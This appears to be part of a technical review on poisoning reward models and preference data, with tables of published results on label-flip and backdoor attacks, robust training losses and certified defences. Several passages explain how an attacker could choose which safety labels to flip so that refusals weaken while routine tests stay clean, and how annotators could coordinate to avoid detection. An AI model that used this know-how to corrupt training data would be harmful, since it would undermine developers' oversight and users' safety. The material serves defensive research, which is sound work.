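In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons and identified 32 features related to safety. They scored each comparison by how much more strongly the preferred response showed the safe features than the rejected one did. Removing the 4% of comparisons with the lowest scores raised the smaller model's result on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, from 92.3 to 94.2, and the larger model's from 94.9 to 96.5.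 Removing the same share at random gave 93.0 and 94.3. This experiment again tested only ordinary noise.

Shi and colleagues also used the score for an attack, flipping the labels of the highest-scoring comparisons. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the score, so each flipped comparison moves from the top of the ranking to the bottom, where the cleaning method would delete it. The cleaning method should catch this attack in principle, but they didn't test it against the attack. In practice, the developer would also have to find the features in a reward model trained on the flipped labels.

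The attack experiments used plain flips with no trigger and compared selection by margin with random selection. The figures are RewardBench safety results, first for the smaller model and then for the larger.

| Labels flipped | Random | Largest margins | Highest safety scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 / 94.9 | 92.3 / 94.9 | 92.3 / 94.9 |
| 0.5% | 93.2 / 94.7 | 89.9 / 93.2 | 83.1 / 86.9 |
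| 1% | 91.9 / 94.5 | 86.1 / 93.0 | 79.7 / 84.2 |
| 2.5% | 92.0 / 93.9 | 82.0 / 87.8 | 78.1 / 82.2 |
| 5% | 92.8 / 93.9 | 77.7 / 81.1 | 71.8 / 75.1 |

Flipping the comparisons with the largest margins did more damage than random flips at every rate. This is better evidence than the backdoor experiments for targeting strongly held preferences, in the sense of large margins. The differences at 0.5% are only slightly larger than the apparent random variation between runs, but those at 2.5% and 5% are too large to dismiss.

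Selecting by margin also made the attack easier to notice. At 5%, the smaller model's result on ordinary chat fell from 89.4 to 57.5, which any routine test would reveal. Flips selected by safety score did more harm to safety but left the chat result at 91.3. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would therefore do better to target a topic than large margins wherever they occur.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) addresses a different problem, detecting altered inputs while a reward model is in use. It trains a classifier to recognise reworded responses, responses with a misleading phrase added, and prompts that contain a backdoor trigger. One of its four reward models was trained on data that was 10% poisoned. On HH-RLHF, the classifier distinguished prompts with the trigger from ordinary ones with 92.7% accuracy using an autoencoder's features, but only 54.3%, barely better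 than guessing, using the model's raw activity. Suppressing the suspicious features restored the right preference in 95% of the pairs with the trigger.

This test did involve adversarial poison, but the classifier was trained on examples that contained the trigger, which a developer would not normally have. If one prompt in a thousand contained the trigger in deployment, and the classifier's error rate were the same on prompts with and without it, the classifier would raise roughly 80 false alarms for each trigger it caught. It also can't detect plain flips, because they leave the prompts and responses unaltered.

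### What accuracy hides

Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy on test pairs. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured how much corruption this check can miss. It randomly swapped between 10% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained two reward models on the results, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion).

DeBERTa's average margin on test pairs halved when 16% of the labels were swapped, and Gemma's halved at 33%. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, although the corrupted model disagreed with the clean one on 11% of pairs. With 30% swapped, accuracy fell by only 4.5 points.

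Part of this follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. If a tenth of all labels are swapped at random, a pair with 99% agreement drops to 89.2%, and its fitted margin falls from 4.60 to 2.11. A pair with 60% agreement drops to 58%, and its margin falls from 0.41 to 0.32. The strong preference loses more than half its margin, while the weak one loses about a fifth. Accuracy doesn't change, because both pairs keep the same winner.

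Other tests can detect the corruption. A statistical comparison using five training runs at each corruption level detected it at every rate from 10% upwards. Comparing one corrupted model with one clean model detected it 64% of the time at 10% and every time at 20%. But these tests require a model trained on labels known to be clean, which developers seldom have, and targeted attacks alter far fewer than 10% of labels.

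Wu also swapped 30% of labels, selected by margin, and got a result that conflicts with Shi and colleagues' finding. Swapping labels on the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal and changed 40% of DeBERTa's verdicts. Swapping them on the pairs with the largest margins left the signal largely intact and changed 23%, about the same as random swaps. Wu infers that a reward model learns mostly from pairs with small margins.

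That is hard to reconcile with the theory. In a model with fixed features, the pairs with the largest margins have feature differences that best match what the model has learned, so reversing them should shrink the margins most. Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that plain flips did more damage when they selected pairs with large margins. No realistic attacker controls 30% of the labels, so the experiment by Shi and colleagues is the better guide to which pairs a developer should check first.

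### Flips compared with softening

When each pair has one label, softening a preference means flipping some of the labels in a group of similar comparisons, which lowers the group's agreement rate. The 50 flips in the first example lower it from 99% to 98.5%. A developer can look for the individual flipped labels or for the change in the rate.

When each pair has many labels, a flipped preference is easier to detect than a softened one. If 99 of a pair's 100 labels favor the refusal, reversing the preference takes 50 flips, which would be obvious to anyone who knew that people usually agree about such requests. Softening it to 95 takes only four. Honest annotators who dissent 1% of the time would produce five or more dissenting labels on about 0.3% of pairs. A single softened pair would therefore look suspicious, but in a dataset with 1,000 such pairs, three or four honestly labeled pairs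 would look just as suspicious.

With only five labels per pair, softening is almost undetectable. One flip turns a 5–0 vote into 4–1, and honest annotators produce at least one dissenting label on about 5% of these pairs. Most public datasets with repeated comparisons have three to five labels per pair, so they could be used to detect many reversed majorities but few softened ones.

A tie is harder to spot than a flip. If a tie counts as half a label for each response, its loss under a model that expects 99% agreement is 2.3, half that of a flip. An annotator who marks a tie can also always say that both responses seemed equally good. Yet on the pair with 100 labels, a tie changes the margin by more than half as much as a flip does.

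Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, try to distinguish these cases while the model trains. Their method compares each labelled pair's margin with the recent average, and takes a margin far above it as a sign of a correct label, one far below as a sign of a flip, and one near it as a sign of a tie. They tested the method with injected noise and ties, not with an attacker who selects targets. A softened strong preference doesn't fit any of the three categories well. The model still has a large margin for the majority's choice, so the method would tend to treat every dissenting label as a flip, including honest ones, and push the pair back towards unanimity.

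### What repeated labels and annotator records add

Wu and colleagues recommend spreading the work over many annotators, collecting many labels for each pair, and taking the majority vote. Among the 70 annotators for their safety dataset, 4 dishonest ones could corrupt nearly 6% of the data. If 6% of annotators were dishonest and the developer assigned pairs at random, dishonest annotators would form a majority on about 1% of pairs with three labels each, and on 0.2% with five. This assumes that the honest annotators agree, as they nearly always would on a strongly held preference.

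Majority voting defeats most attempts at softening, but it gives a 99% preference and a 60% preference the same firm label. Keeping the individual votes preserves that difference and lets the developer examine each annotator's record.

If 50 annotators each labelled 200 of the 10,000 comparisons in the earlier example, with 1% honest dissent, an honest annotator would dissent about twice. A single attacker who made all 50 flips would have about 52 dissenting labels and would stand out. If ten attackers made five flips each, a rule that flags anyone with seven or more dissenting labels would catch about six of them and would rarely flag an honest annotator. If 25 attackers made two flips each, the same rule would catch only one or two. Checking annotator records therefore forces an attacker to recruit accomplices or create many accounts, but it doesn't rule out a coordinated attack.

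The same records can be used to check label quality. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares two ways to monitor annotators when no true label exists: checking their answers against an expert's, and checking whether they answer the same question consistently. A dishonest annotator could pass the consistency check by giving the same false answer twice. The expert check suits strongly held preferences better, because experts would seldom disagree about them. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) tests methods that find unreliable labellers without using correct answers, partly on 10,461 preference questions that two ordinary labellers and two experts had each answered. It simulates noisy labellers, who are easier to find than attackers who answer honestly except on their targets.

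If a training platform changed the labels after annotators had submitted them, none of these checks would identify who was responsible. The developer could show annotators their recorded choices and ask whether they were correct, but the human experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* suggests that many people wouldn't notice a change. Wu asked 50 people to choose the better of two responses in 20 comparisons each. After four of those choices, Wu showed them the rejected response on the next page, described it as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants objected in only 18 of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 missed all four swaps. In 42 cases, they gave reasons that fitted the response they had rejected.

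Few of these preferences were strong. The participants agreed with the original HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time, and the page showed them one response without the alternative. People would probably be quicker to notice if their recorded choice were switched from a refusal to instructions for a nerve agent, though the experiment didn't test this. Storing a copy of each label outside the platform when the annotator submits it would expose the change without relying on anyone's memory.

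## Can training be made less sensitive to a few altered labels?

Even careful checks will miss some false labels, so a developer might also want to limit how much damage each one can do. Xu and Kankanhalli argue that this means weakening near-certain preferences, because a model that represents them will be fragile in some of its other predictions. They suggest keeping strong preferences in models that only suppress unsafe behaviour in a limited domain, and weakening them in general-purpose models, where fragile predictions could cause trouble almost anywhere. This doesn't settle the case of the dangerous request, because a general-purpose assistant has to refuse reliably and also behave sensibly on comparisons that nobody labelled.

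### What a weaker safety preference gives up

Suppose refusing gives a response a margin of 4.60 over another that is otherwise equally good, and the developer's training method cuts this margin to 2.11. If beta is 0.1 and the reference model gives both responses equally often, the optimal model still favours the refusal by more than a billion to one, so for this pair alone, the weakening makes almost no difference.

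The drawback appears when the refusal is worse in other ways. Suppose the instructions are clearer, friendlier and more detailed, and that 80% of people prefer each of these qualities when nothing else differs. In a reward model that adds such qualities together, each is worth 1.39. They total 4.16, which is less than the refusal's 4.60. But 10% label smoothing (described below), which treats every label as less certain, cuts the 4.60 to 2.11 and each 1.39 only to 1.05. The three qualities now total 3.14, so the instructions score higher. Methods like this weaken strong preferences more than moderate ones, so a few ordinary preferences can together override a near-absolute one.

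### What each loss does at 99% agreement

Label smoothing replaces each firm label with a slightly hedged one. If $m$ is the margin in favour of the labelled choice, the loss is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the amount of hedging. On average, this has the same effect as swapping a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels at random, so with $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 the margin at 99% agreement falls to 2.11. No margin can exceed 2.20, even on a unanimous pair.

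IPO (identity preference optimization) gives DPO's margin a fixed target instead:

$$\left(m - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2.$$

Under IPO, raising the margin above one half increases the loss. For a pair with agreement rate $p$, the best margin is $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$, so 99% agreement gives 0.49. Flipping one label in 100 lowers the best margin by 0.01 whether people agreed or were evenly split, so IPO removes the extra effect that a flip would otherwise have on near-unanimous pairs.

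Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, take the opposite approach with a loss called rDPO. They assume that somebody or something has flipped each label at random with a known probability $\varepsilon$, and they subtract the average effect of those flips:

$$\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

If the developer assumes that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels is wrong, the fitted probability becomes $(p-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is more extreme than the observed agreement rate $p$. With an assumed flip rate of 0.5%, the margin at 99% agreement rises from 4.60 to 5.28, and one flip lowers it by 1.11 instead of 0.70. If the assumed flip rate exceeds the share of dissenting labels (1% at 99% agreement), the loss on the pair has no minimum and training can widen the margin without limit.

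The table applies these losses to the refusal, the full instructions and the half instructions, with 100 labels on each of the two compared pairs. The last two columns show how often the optimal model chooses the refusal over the half instructions, a pair that has no labels. They assume that beta is 0.1 and that the reference model gives the responses equal probability.

| Loss | Margin at 99% | Fall after one flip | Refusal over half instructions | After two flips |
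|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 4.60 | 0.70 | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| Label smoothing, 1% | 3.90 | 0.41 | 98% | 5% |
| Label smoothing, 10% | 2.11 | 0.08 | 69% | 32% |
| IPO | 0.49 | 0.01 | 52% | 48% |
| rDPO, 0.5% assumed flips | 5.28 | 1.11 | 99.998% | 0.5% |

Two flips reverse the order under every loss. Each loss converts agreement rates into margins symmetrically around 50%, so the refusal stays ahead of the half instructions only while the two observed rates, 0.99 and 0.02, sum to more than 1. Smoothing and IPO make the swing smaller, but two false labels still reverse the preference. Even before any attack, both also leave the model much less inclined to refuse. Under IPO, a smaller beta would restore some of that inclination, along with some of the sensitivity. At a beta of 0.01, the two shares would be 73% and 27%.

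### Estimating which labels to trust

The losses above treat every label in the same way. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate how likely each label is to be correct while the model trains. If the model gives the labelled choice a probability $p$, and the annotator is right with probability $\eta$, the label's weight is

$$w = \frac{\eta\,p}{\eta\,p + (1-\eta)(1-p)}.$$

Training then uses the label with weight $w$ and its reverse with weight $1-w$. It also updates each annotator's reliability to the average weight of their labels.

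Suppose the model expects 99% of people to choose the refusal, and an annotator with 90% reliability chooses the instructions. The label gets a weight of 0.083, so training treats it mostly as a vote for refusal. On an evenly divided pair, the same annotator's label gets a weight of 0.9. RE-PO therefore gives the most protection to strongly held preferences that the model has already learned. The protection is weaker against an attacker with a good record. If an annotator has an estimated reliability of 99% and lies about only a few targets, the same false label gets a weight of 0.5. Honest annotators who disagree with the majority also lose influence, which pushes the model towards unanimity.

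Cao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares responses with reference answers. Adding RE-PO to DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 40.8% to 44.1%. Label smoothing reached 41.3% and rDPO 37.3%. The training dataset didn't identify annotators, so RE-PO treated all labels as coming from one person. On MultiPref, which has 227 identified annotators, RE-PO raised the rate from 36.7% to 41.1%.

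Results on Mistral-7B depended on the starting estimate of reliability. A value of 0.9 gave 35.5%, while 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 each gave about 31%. Plain DPO gave 28.5%. Cao and colleagues also added synthetic noise and estimated its rate accurately, but they didn't test an attacker who chooses targets. They warn that the method might fail if the starting model is badly misaligned, because it could then assign high confidence to the wrong labels.

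*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that discards suspicious labels. It matches the reward model's predictions to the labels of similar texts and leaves a set share of the worst matches out of training. The method would probably discard a single false label among many consistent refusals. But if an attacker had flipped most of the labels on one narrow subject, the honest labels would be the poor matches.

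### Random errors and chosen flips

rDPO works well when its assumption holds. Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of labels at random in a set of film-review comparisons and trained GPT-2-large on them. After 1,000 steps the average reward was 0.99 with rDPO, the same as DPO achieved on clean data. Plain DPO reached 0.88 on the noisy data, label smoothing 0.83 and IPO 0.82. The correction does need more data, by a factor of about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is 25 at a flip rate of 40%.

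The developer also has to know the flip rate, or tune it on held-out data. Pan and colleagues ran an automatic error detector on five public datasets. The share of labels it flagged ranged from 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF to 48% in the Stanford Human Preferences data, and was 39% in HH-RLHF. Some of the flagged labels presumably reflect honest disagreement, so these shares can't be used as flip rates.

An attacker who chooses which labels to flip breaks rDPO's assumption that every label is equally likely to be flipped, even if the developer knows the overall rate exactly. If a dataset of 10,000 comparisons includes 100 about one dangerous subject, and only those 100 have false labels, the flip rate is 1% overall but 100% on that subject. rDPO then trains the model to hold the false preference more firmly than the standard loss would. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their loss moves the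 model more aggressively in the wrong direction on a flipped label. It follows from their formulas that a flip changes a label's pull on the model by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, compared with 1 under the standard loss. At an assumed flip rate of 30%, that change is 2.5 times as large. Label smoothing instead reduces it to $1-2\varepsilon$.

Fu and colleagues compared training losses under their backdoor attack, using Llama-2-7B and HH-RLHF. Attack success is how many points helpfulness or harmlessness fell when the prompt contained the trigger. The last column shows how far the two scores moved on average without the trigger. SimPO and SLiC-HF are other alternatives to DPO. SimPO drops the reference model and adjusts for length, while SLiC-HF stops rewarding a wider margin once it is large enough.

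| Loss | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average | Shift without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.2 | 22.7 | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| IPO | 29.5 | 15.9 | 22.7 | 11.6 |
| rDPO | 37.7 | 19.4 | 28.6 | 4.9 |
| SimPO | 32.9 | 22.2 | 27.6 | 4.3 |
| SLiC-HF | 37.3 | 19.6 | 28.4 | 4.6 |

IPO reduced the attack's average effect by about a quarter, which Fu and colleagues attribute partly to less overfitting, while rDPO barely helped. But without the trigger, the poison changed the IPO model's behaviour more than the DPO model's, particularly its helpfulness, which moved by 21 points compared with 12. A developer would be more likely to notice such a change, but it would also affect every user. These results come from one model and one kind of attack, and the comparison didn't vary how strongly people held the altered preferences.

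### Removing the comparisons with the most pull

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed two defences designed for chosen flips. Both score each comparison by the size of the push that a flip gives the gradient in the log-linear model,

$$s_i = \beta\lVert v_i\rVert,$$

where $v_i$ is the feature difference. The score is the same whichever response won, so a developer can compute it from poisoned data.

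Trim-K removes the $K$ comparisons with the largest scores before training. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but reduces their weight to $e^{-(K+1-r)/\tau}$, where $r$ is the comparison's rank and a larger $\tau$ makes the reduction smaller. In the main experiment, the top-ranked comparison kept 9% of its weight, and the comparison at rank $K$ kept almost 100%.

Neither method uses agreement rates or margins. A unanimous preference between two similar texts stays in the data, while an evenly divided one between very different texts may be removed. A refusal and a page of instructions probably differ a lot in their features, so trimming could remove many of the safety comparisons that a developer most wants to keep.

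The guarantee requires $K$ to be at least the true number of flips. It also assumes that training uses the full dataset at each step and stays within a fixed distance of the reference model, and that the retained comparisons cover every direction in which the weights move. If $\delta$ is the largest score left after trimming, the gradient under attack differs from that of DPO on clean data by at most

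$$B + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}, \qquad B \le \frac{K\delta + \sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th largest score and $B$ is the bias from discarding honest data. The second term in the total accounts for the flipped labels that remain after trimming. Dividing the total by the curvature of the loss bounds the change in the model's weights, so this bound is loose where margins are large.

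This bound doesn't prove that trimming helps. Without any defence, $K$ flips can shift the gradient by at most $\sum s_{(j)}/N$, and the formula for $B$ includes that sum. The bound computed from the scores can therefore never be smaller than the worst case for undefended DPO, and neither can the corresponding bound for Soft-Trim-K. If the developer removes 30% of the data, every removed comparison has a score of 1, and the cutoff is 0.5, the undefended shift is at most 0.30, while the bound for Trim-K is 0.66. Trimming improves the worst case only if the actual bias is much smaller than its formula allows. In this example, it would have to be below about 0.09. That could happen if the removed comparisons affect training in roughly the same way as the ones that remain.

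Yang and colleagues tested the methods on 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford data, with 30% of the labels flipped. The figures are Kullback-Leibler divergences that measure how far each model's choices among 100 candidate responses differed from those of a model trained with DPO on clean data, so lower is better. "Penalty" means a ridge penalty.

| Method | No attack | Random flips | Largest feature differences | Flips chosen to reach a target |
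|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO, penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K, penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K, penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

rDPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones. Trim-K did very well when the attacker flipped the comparisons with the largest feature differences, because it deleted every false label. Against the targeted attack, the deleted comparisons included only 42% of the flips. The share of false labels in the remaining data fell from 30% to just 25%, and the loss of honest data left the model further from the clean one than plain DPO.

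With the penalty, Trim-K reduced the targeted attack's effect by 9% compared with the penalty alone. WDPO did slightly better still. It is designed for shifts in whose preferences the data represent, and it stayed about 0.10 from clean DPO whether or not the data had been attacked. The zeros for trimming in the first column apply only if the developer knows there was no attack and sets $K$ to 0. Removing 48,000 clean comparisons would instead give 0.018 with Trim-K and 0.007 with Soft-Trim-K.

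Yang and colleagues also tested the penalty alone on three smaller datasets, where the results were less favourable. These tests all used targeted flips, and the measure covered only two responses per prompt, so the figures aren't comparable with those above.

| Dataset and share flipped | DPO | DPO, penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K, penalty | Soft-Trim-K | Soft-Trim-K, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
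| Stanford, 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Stanford, 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 | 0.117 | 0.041 |
| HH-RLHF, 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.014 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF, 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 | 0.134 | 0.072 |
| UltraFeedback, 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback, 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 | 0.073 | 0.031 |

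Trim-K without the penalty never beat plain DPO on these datasets, including at the 10% and 20% flip rates. The penalty helped at 30% but did harm at 5%, which is already a large attack, and adding either kind of trimming to it changed these results by at most 0.004. When Yang and colleagues used the clean model to choose the best $K$ for Trim-K without the penalty against a 20% attack, they chose zero in eight of nine runs. The method might still be useful against an attacker known to favour large feature differences, but developers have little reason to expect such an attacker.

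### Would rankings help?

Xu and Kankanhalli suggest replacing pairs with rankings of three or more responses. The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings by treating each one as a series of choices, first the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_K) = \prod_{u=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{r_u}}{\sum_{v=u}^{K}e^{r_v}}.$$

Xu and Kankanhalli prove that, for rankings of $K \ge 3$ responses, the region where one probability changes more than $M$ times as much as another has an area of $b^2/(6aM^2)$. Both $a$ and $b$ depend on the scores, with $a$ above 1 and $b$ below 1. This area is smaller than the corresponding area for the Bradley-Terry model for every $M$ above 1. At $M = 2$, it is at most 4.2% of the unit square, compared with 7.4% for Bradley-Terry.

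The two areas measure different things, however. In the Bradley-Terry analysis, the sides of the square are agreement rates for two different pairs, and each can take any value between 0 and 1. For rankings, the sides are the probabilities of two complete rankings that differ only in the order of the last two responses. These can't sum to more than 1, so no real case can fall in half of the square. Four responses have 24 possible rankings, so most rankings must have low probabilities, and the sensitive region lies close to zero. A smaller region could therefore contain a larger share of real cases.

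Setting $K$ to 2 confirms the mismatch. The ranking model then becomes the Bradley-Terry model, but the area formula gives 4.2% at $M = 2$ instead of 7.4%.

The theorem also doesn't cover the prediction that matters in the running example, which is the inferred preference for the refusal over the half instructions. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the probability that one response ranks above another is still the logistic function of their score difference. These differences still add, so the inferred preference is exactly as sensitive to the other two pairs as before.

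Rankings can also help because an annotator who ranks the refusal, the half instructions and the full instructions compares the refusal with the half instructions directly. Xu and Kankanhalli note that longer rankings cost more to collect. Longer rankings also give a dishonest annotator more influence per record, since one false ranking of four responses can misstate six pairwise preferences.

### What developers can do at low cost

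Adding direct comparisons is the easiest way to protect a preference that the model would otherwise infer through a third response. In the earlier example, ten labels comparing the refusal with the half instructions removed about three quarters of the leverage of a flip on the near-unanimous pair. Unlike smoothing and IPO, they did not weaken the preference for refusal over the full instructions.

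To find good candidates, a developer can use an existing reward model to look for two responses with nearly equal scores that are both far above, or both far below, the score of a third. Most public datasets have only two responses per prompt, so the developer may first have to generate a partial answer to each dangerous request. The developer doesn't need to label every such pair ten times, because a reward model learns across similar requests. One label on each of a few hundred requests should provide much of the same benefit. These labels are also attractive targets for an attacker, so the developer should divide them among several annotators.

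Light label smoothing is another option that takes little extra compute. At 1%, it lowers the margin at 99% agreement from 4.60 to 3.90 and cuts the effect of one flipped label from 0.70 to 0.41. It also keeps margins on unanimous pairs finite, at no more than 4.60. Before using a higher setting, developers should train a small model with and without smoothing and compare how often each partially answers dangerous requests, because the preference for refusing outright over giving half the instructions is among the first that heavier smoothing weakens.

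## Can certification bound the damage?

Direct comparisons and light smoothing reduce an attacker's influence, but neither rules out untried attacks. A certificate would, because it is a proof that altering up to a stated number of training records cannot change a stated output, or cannot push it past a stated bound.

To certify the refusal in the example of the dangerous request, a developer has to say which changes the proof allows (flips only, or also added and deleted comparisons) and how many. The developer also has to say what the proof protects, which could be the order of two scores, the size of the margin or the text the model writes. Finally, the developer has to choose between a guarantee for one prompt and a guarantee about average behaviour, which Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, call pointwise and distributional. If one prompt in a thousand asks for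 something dangerous, a model that always complied would still behave well on 99.9% of prompts, so a guarantee about the average could miss the failure.

### Partition and vote

Levine and Feizi divide the training data into separate parts, train one model on each part and let the models vote. A fixed rule assigns each record to a part based only on that record, so adding or deleting a record affects only one model's training data and can change at most one vote.

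Suppose 100 models vote 80 to 20 for the refusal over the instructions. Each altered record can switch at most one vote. After 29 altered records, the refusal still leads by at least 51 to 49, whichever records the attacker chose, but a thirtieth could produce a tie.

A label flip amounts to deleting one record and adding another. If the assignment rule depends on the label, the flipped record may land in a different part and affect two models, and the same 80 to 20 vote is then certified against only 14 flips. Levine and Feizi's variant for label flips uses a rule that ignores labels. It also lets every model learn features from the whole dataset without its labels. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, this variant certified at least half of the test images against more than 300 flips. The general method did so against nine added or deleted images.

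*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting also covers backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger, because the votes can be counted for each prompt as it arrives.

The developer must train, store and run every model in the ensemble, and each one learns from a small fraction of the data. The certificate is also loose, because it assumes that a single altered record can make a model vote for anything. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, replaced that assumption with a calculation of how many label flips each model can withstand. On CIFAR-10, the median certificate was 219 flips with ten models and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, a set of handwritten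 digits, it was 356 flips with 12 models and 82 with 1,200. These results used strong regularization, and the calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, so it doesn't carry over directly to a language model.

### Smoothing over random flips

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) describes a method based on deliberately adding random noise to the training labels. The smoothed answer to a question is the one a model would give most often if it were trained many times, each time after flipping each training label independently with probability $q$.

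An attacker who alters $r$ labels changes the data that the noise acts on. But many of the noisy datasets could have come from either version, so the vote can shift only so far. If a share $p$ of the models gives the winning answer, that answer can't change as long as

$$r \le \frac{\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

More noise (a higher $q$) hides the attacker's changes better, but it also makes the models less accurate, which lowers $p$. With $p$ at 0.99, the formula covers 19 flips when $q$ is 0.4 and none when $q$ is 0.1.

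Taken literally, the method requires many training runs. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this by using a linear model fitted by least squares, whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. They can then bound $p$ with a formula, which takes about as much computation as ordinary classification. On CIFAR-10, the model classified half of the test images correctly with a guarantee that those predictions would not change if up to 175 training labels were flipped. A slower calculation gives a tighter bound that covers about twice as many flips for the same $p$.

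A developer would have to estimate $p$ by repeated training, because a language model's output isn't a weighted sum of its training labels. Showing with 99.9% confidence that $p$ is at least 0.99 would take about 690 runs, all giving the same answer. At the setting that covers 19 flips, each run would use data with 40% of the labels flipped at random.

### Bounding every weight that training could reach

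The third route leaves the training procedure alone and analyses it. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, keep a range of possible values for every weight in the network:

1. Before training, each range contains only the weight's actual starting value.
2. At each step, the method calculates the smallest and largest update that each weight could receive. It allows for up to $n$ altered records in the current batch, and for earlier alterations that may have left the weights anywhere in their ranges.
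3. It widens the ranges to include all those updates.
4. After training, it calculates the lowest and highest output that weights within the ranges could produce.

If the refusal's lowest possible score is above the instructions' highest possible score, no permitted attack can reverse their order. This guarantee extends to added or deleted records only if the developer caps the size of each record's gradient during training.

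This usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, and the developer ends up with one model instead of hundreds. But the ranges become very wide, because Sosnin and colleagues pick the $n$ worst records separately for each weight, although no real set of records would be the worst for all weights at once. The bounds weaken quickly in deeper networks, and useful ones often require larger batches and fewer passes over the data than usual. The limit of $n$ also applies to each batch, not to the whole dataset.

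On MNIST, the method never beat partition and vote, and it beat smoothing only for small numbers of flips. Mohgaonkar and colleagues criticise the bounds as vacuous after just a few training steps, especially with several classes. Preference training should be easier, since each comparison has only two outcomes. But the networks that Sosnin and colleagues tested are far smaller than a language model, and their largest test, on a network that steers a car, covered only the training of its final layers.

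### Certificates for generated text

The certification work closest to preference alignment uses voting. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, present their certificates as the first for language generation, including generation by models trained on preferences. They define two properties for a given prompt and number of altered records. An output is stable if altering that many records cannot change any of its tokens, the words or word fragments that a model writes one at a time. It is valid if altering that many records cannot make the model produce a specified harmful token or phrase.

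Validity is the more useful property for a refusal, since many wordings are harmless. It is also easier to guarantee. Suppose 20 models choose the next token, with 12 votes for one safe token, 8 for another and none for the unsafe one. Three altered records could change the winner, but the unsafe token would need seven to tie for the lead. Ghitu and Wicker's method, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates how many votes an attacker must move by taking them one at a time from whichever token is leading. For a longer response, the models vote on each token in turn, and the weakest certificate for any token applies to the whole response.

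For alignment, they divided HH-RLHF into 20 parts and trained a model on each with DPO. They tested three language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The table gives stability after one, five and nine altered records. In a run-off, every model votes again between the two leading tokens.

| Model | First token certified, simple vote | First token certified, run-off | Average certified length in tokens, run-off |
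|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 95% / 70% / 46% | 100% / 96% / 62% | 8.1 / 3.7 / 0.8 |
| Gemma2-2B | 86% / 45% / 10% | 100% / 91% / 42% | 8.3 / 3.2 / 0.8 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 92% / 67% / 23% | 100% / 95% / 54% | 8.0 / 4.5 / 1.3 |

The eight-token certificates in the paper's abstract cover only one altered record. A simple vote among 20 models can cover at most nine altered records, while HH-RLHF has about 160,800 comparisons. Ghitu and Wicker also count a flipped label as two changes, so nine changes cover only four flips unless the method ignores labels when it divides the data into parts.

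The validity test used the unsafe responses in HH-RLHF as the text to rule out. With nine altered records, it certified the first token on 26–55% of prompts. A second calculation, which required one attack to succeed on many prompts at once, raised this to 93–99%.

These validity figures are less reliable than the stability figures because the published formulas contain errors. The formula for a single prompt returns the total number of votes the unsafe token would end up with, including any it already had. If 12 models vote for a safe token and 8 for the unsafe one, three altered records are enough to put the unsafe token ahead, but the formula gives 10. The printed calculation for many prompts lets the attacker use only models that already vote for the unsafe token, which contradicts the explanation beside it. If the code matches the printed versions, the validity figures are too high.

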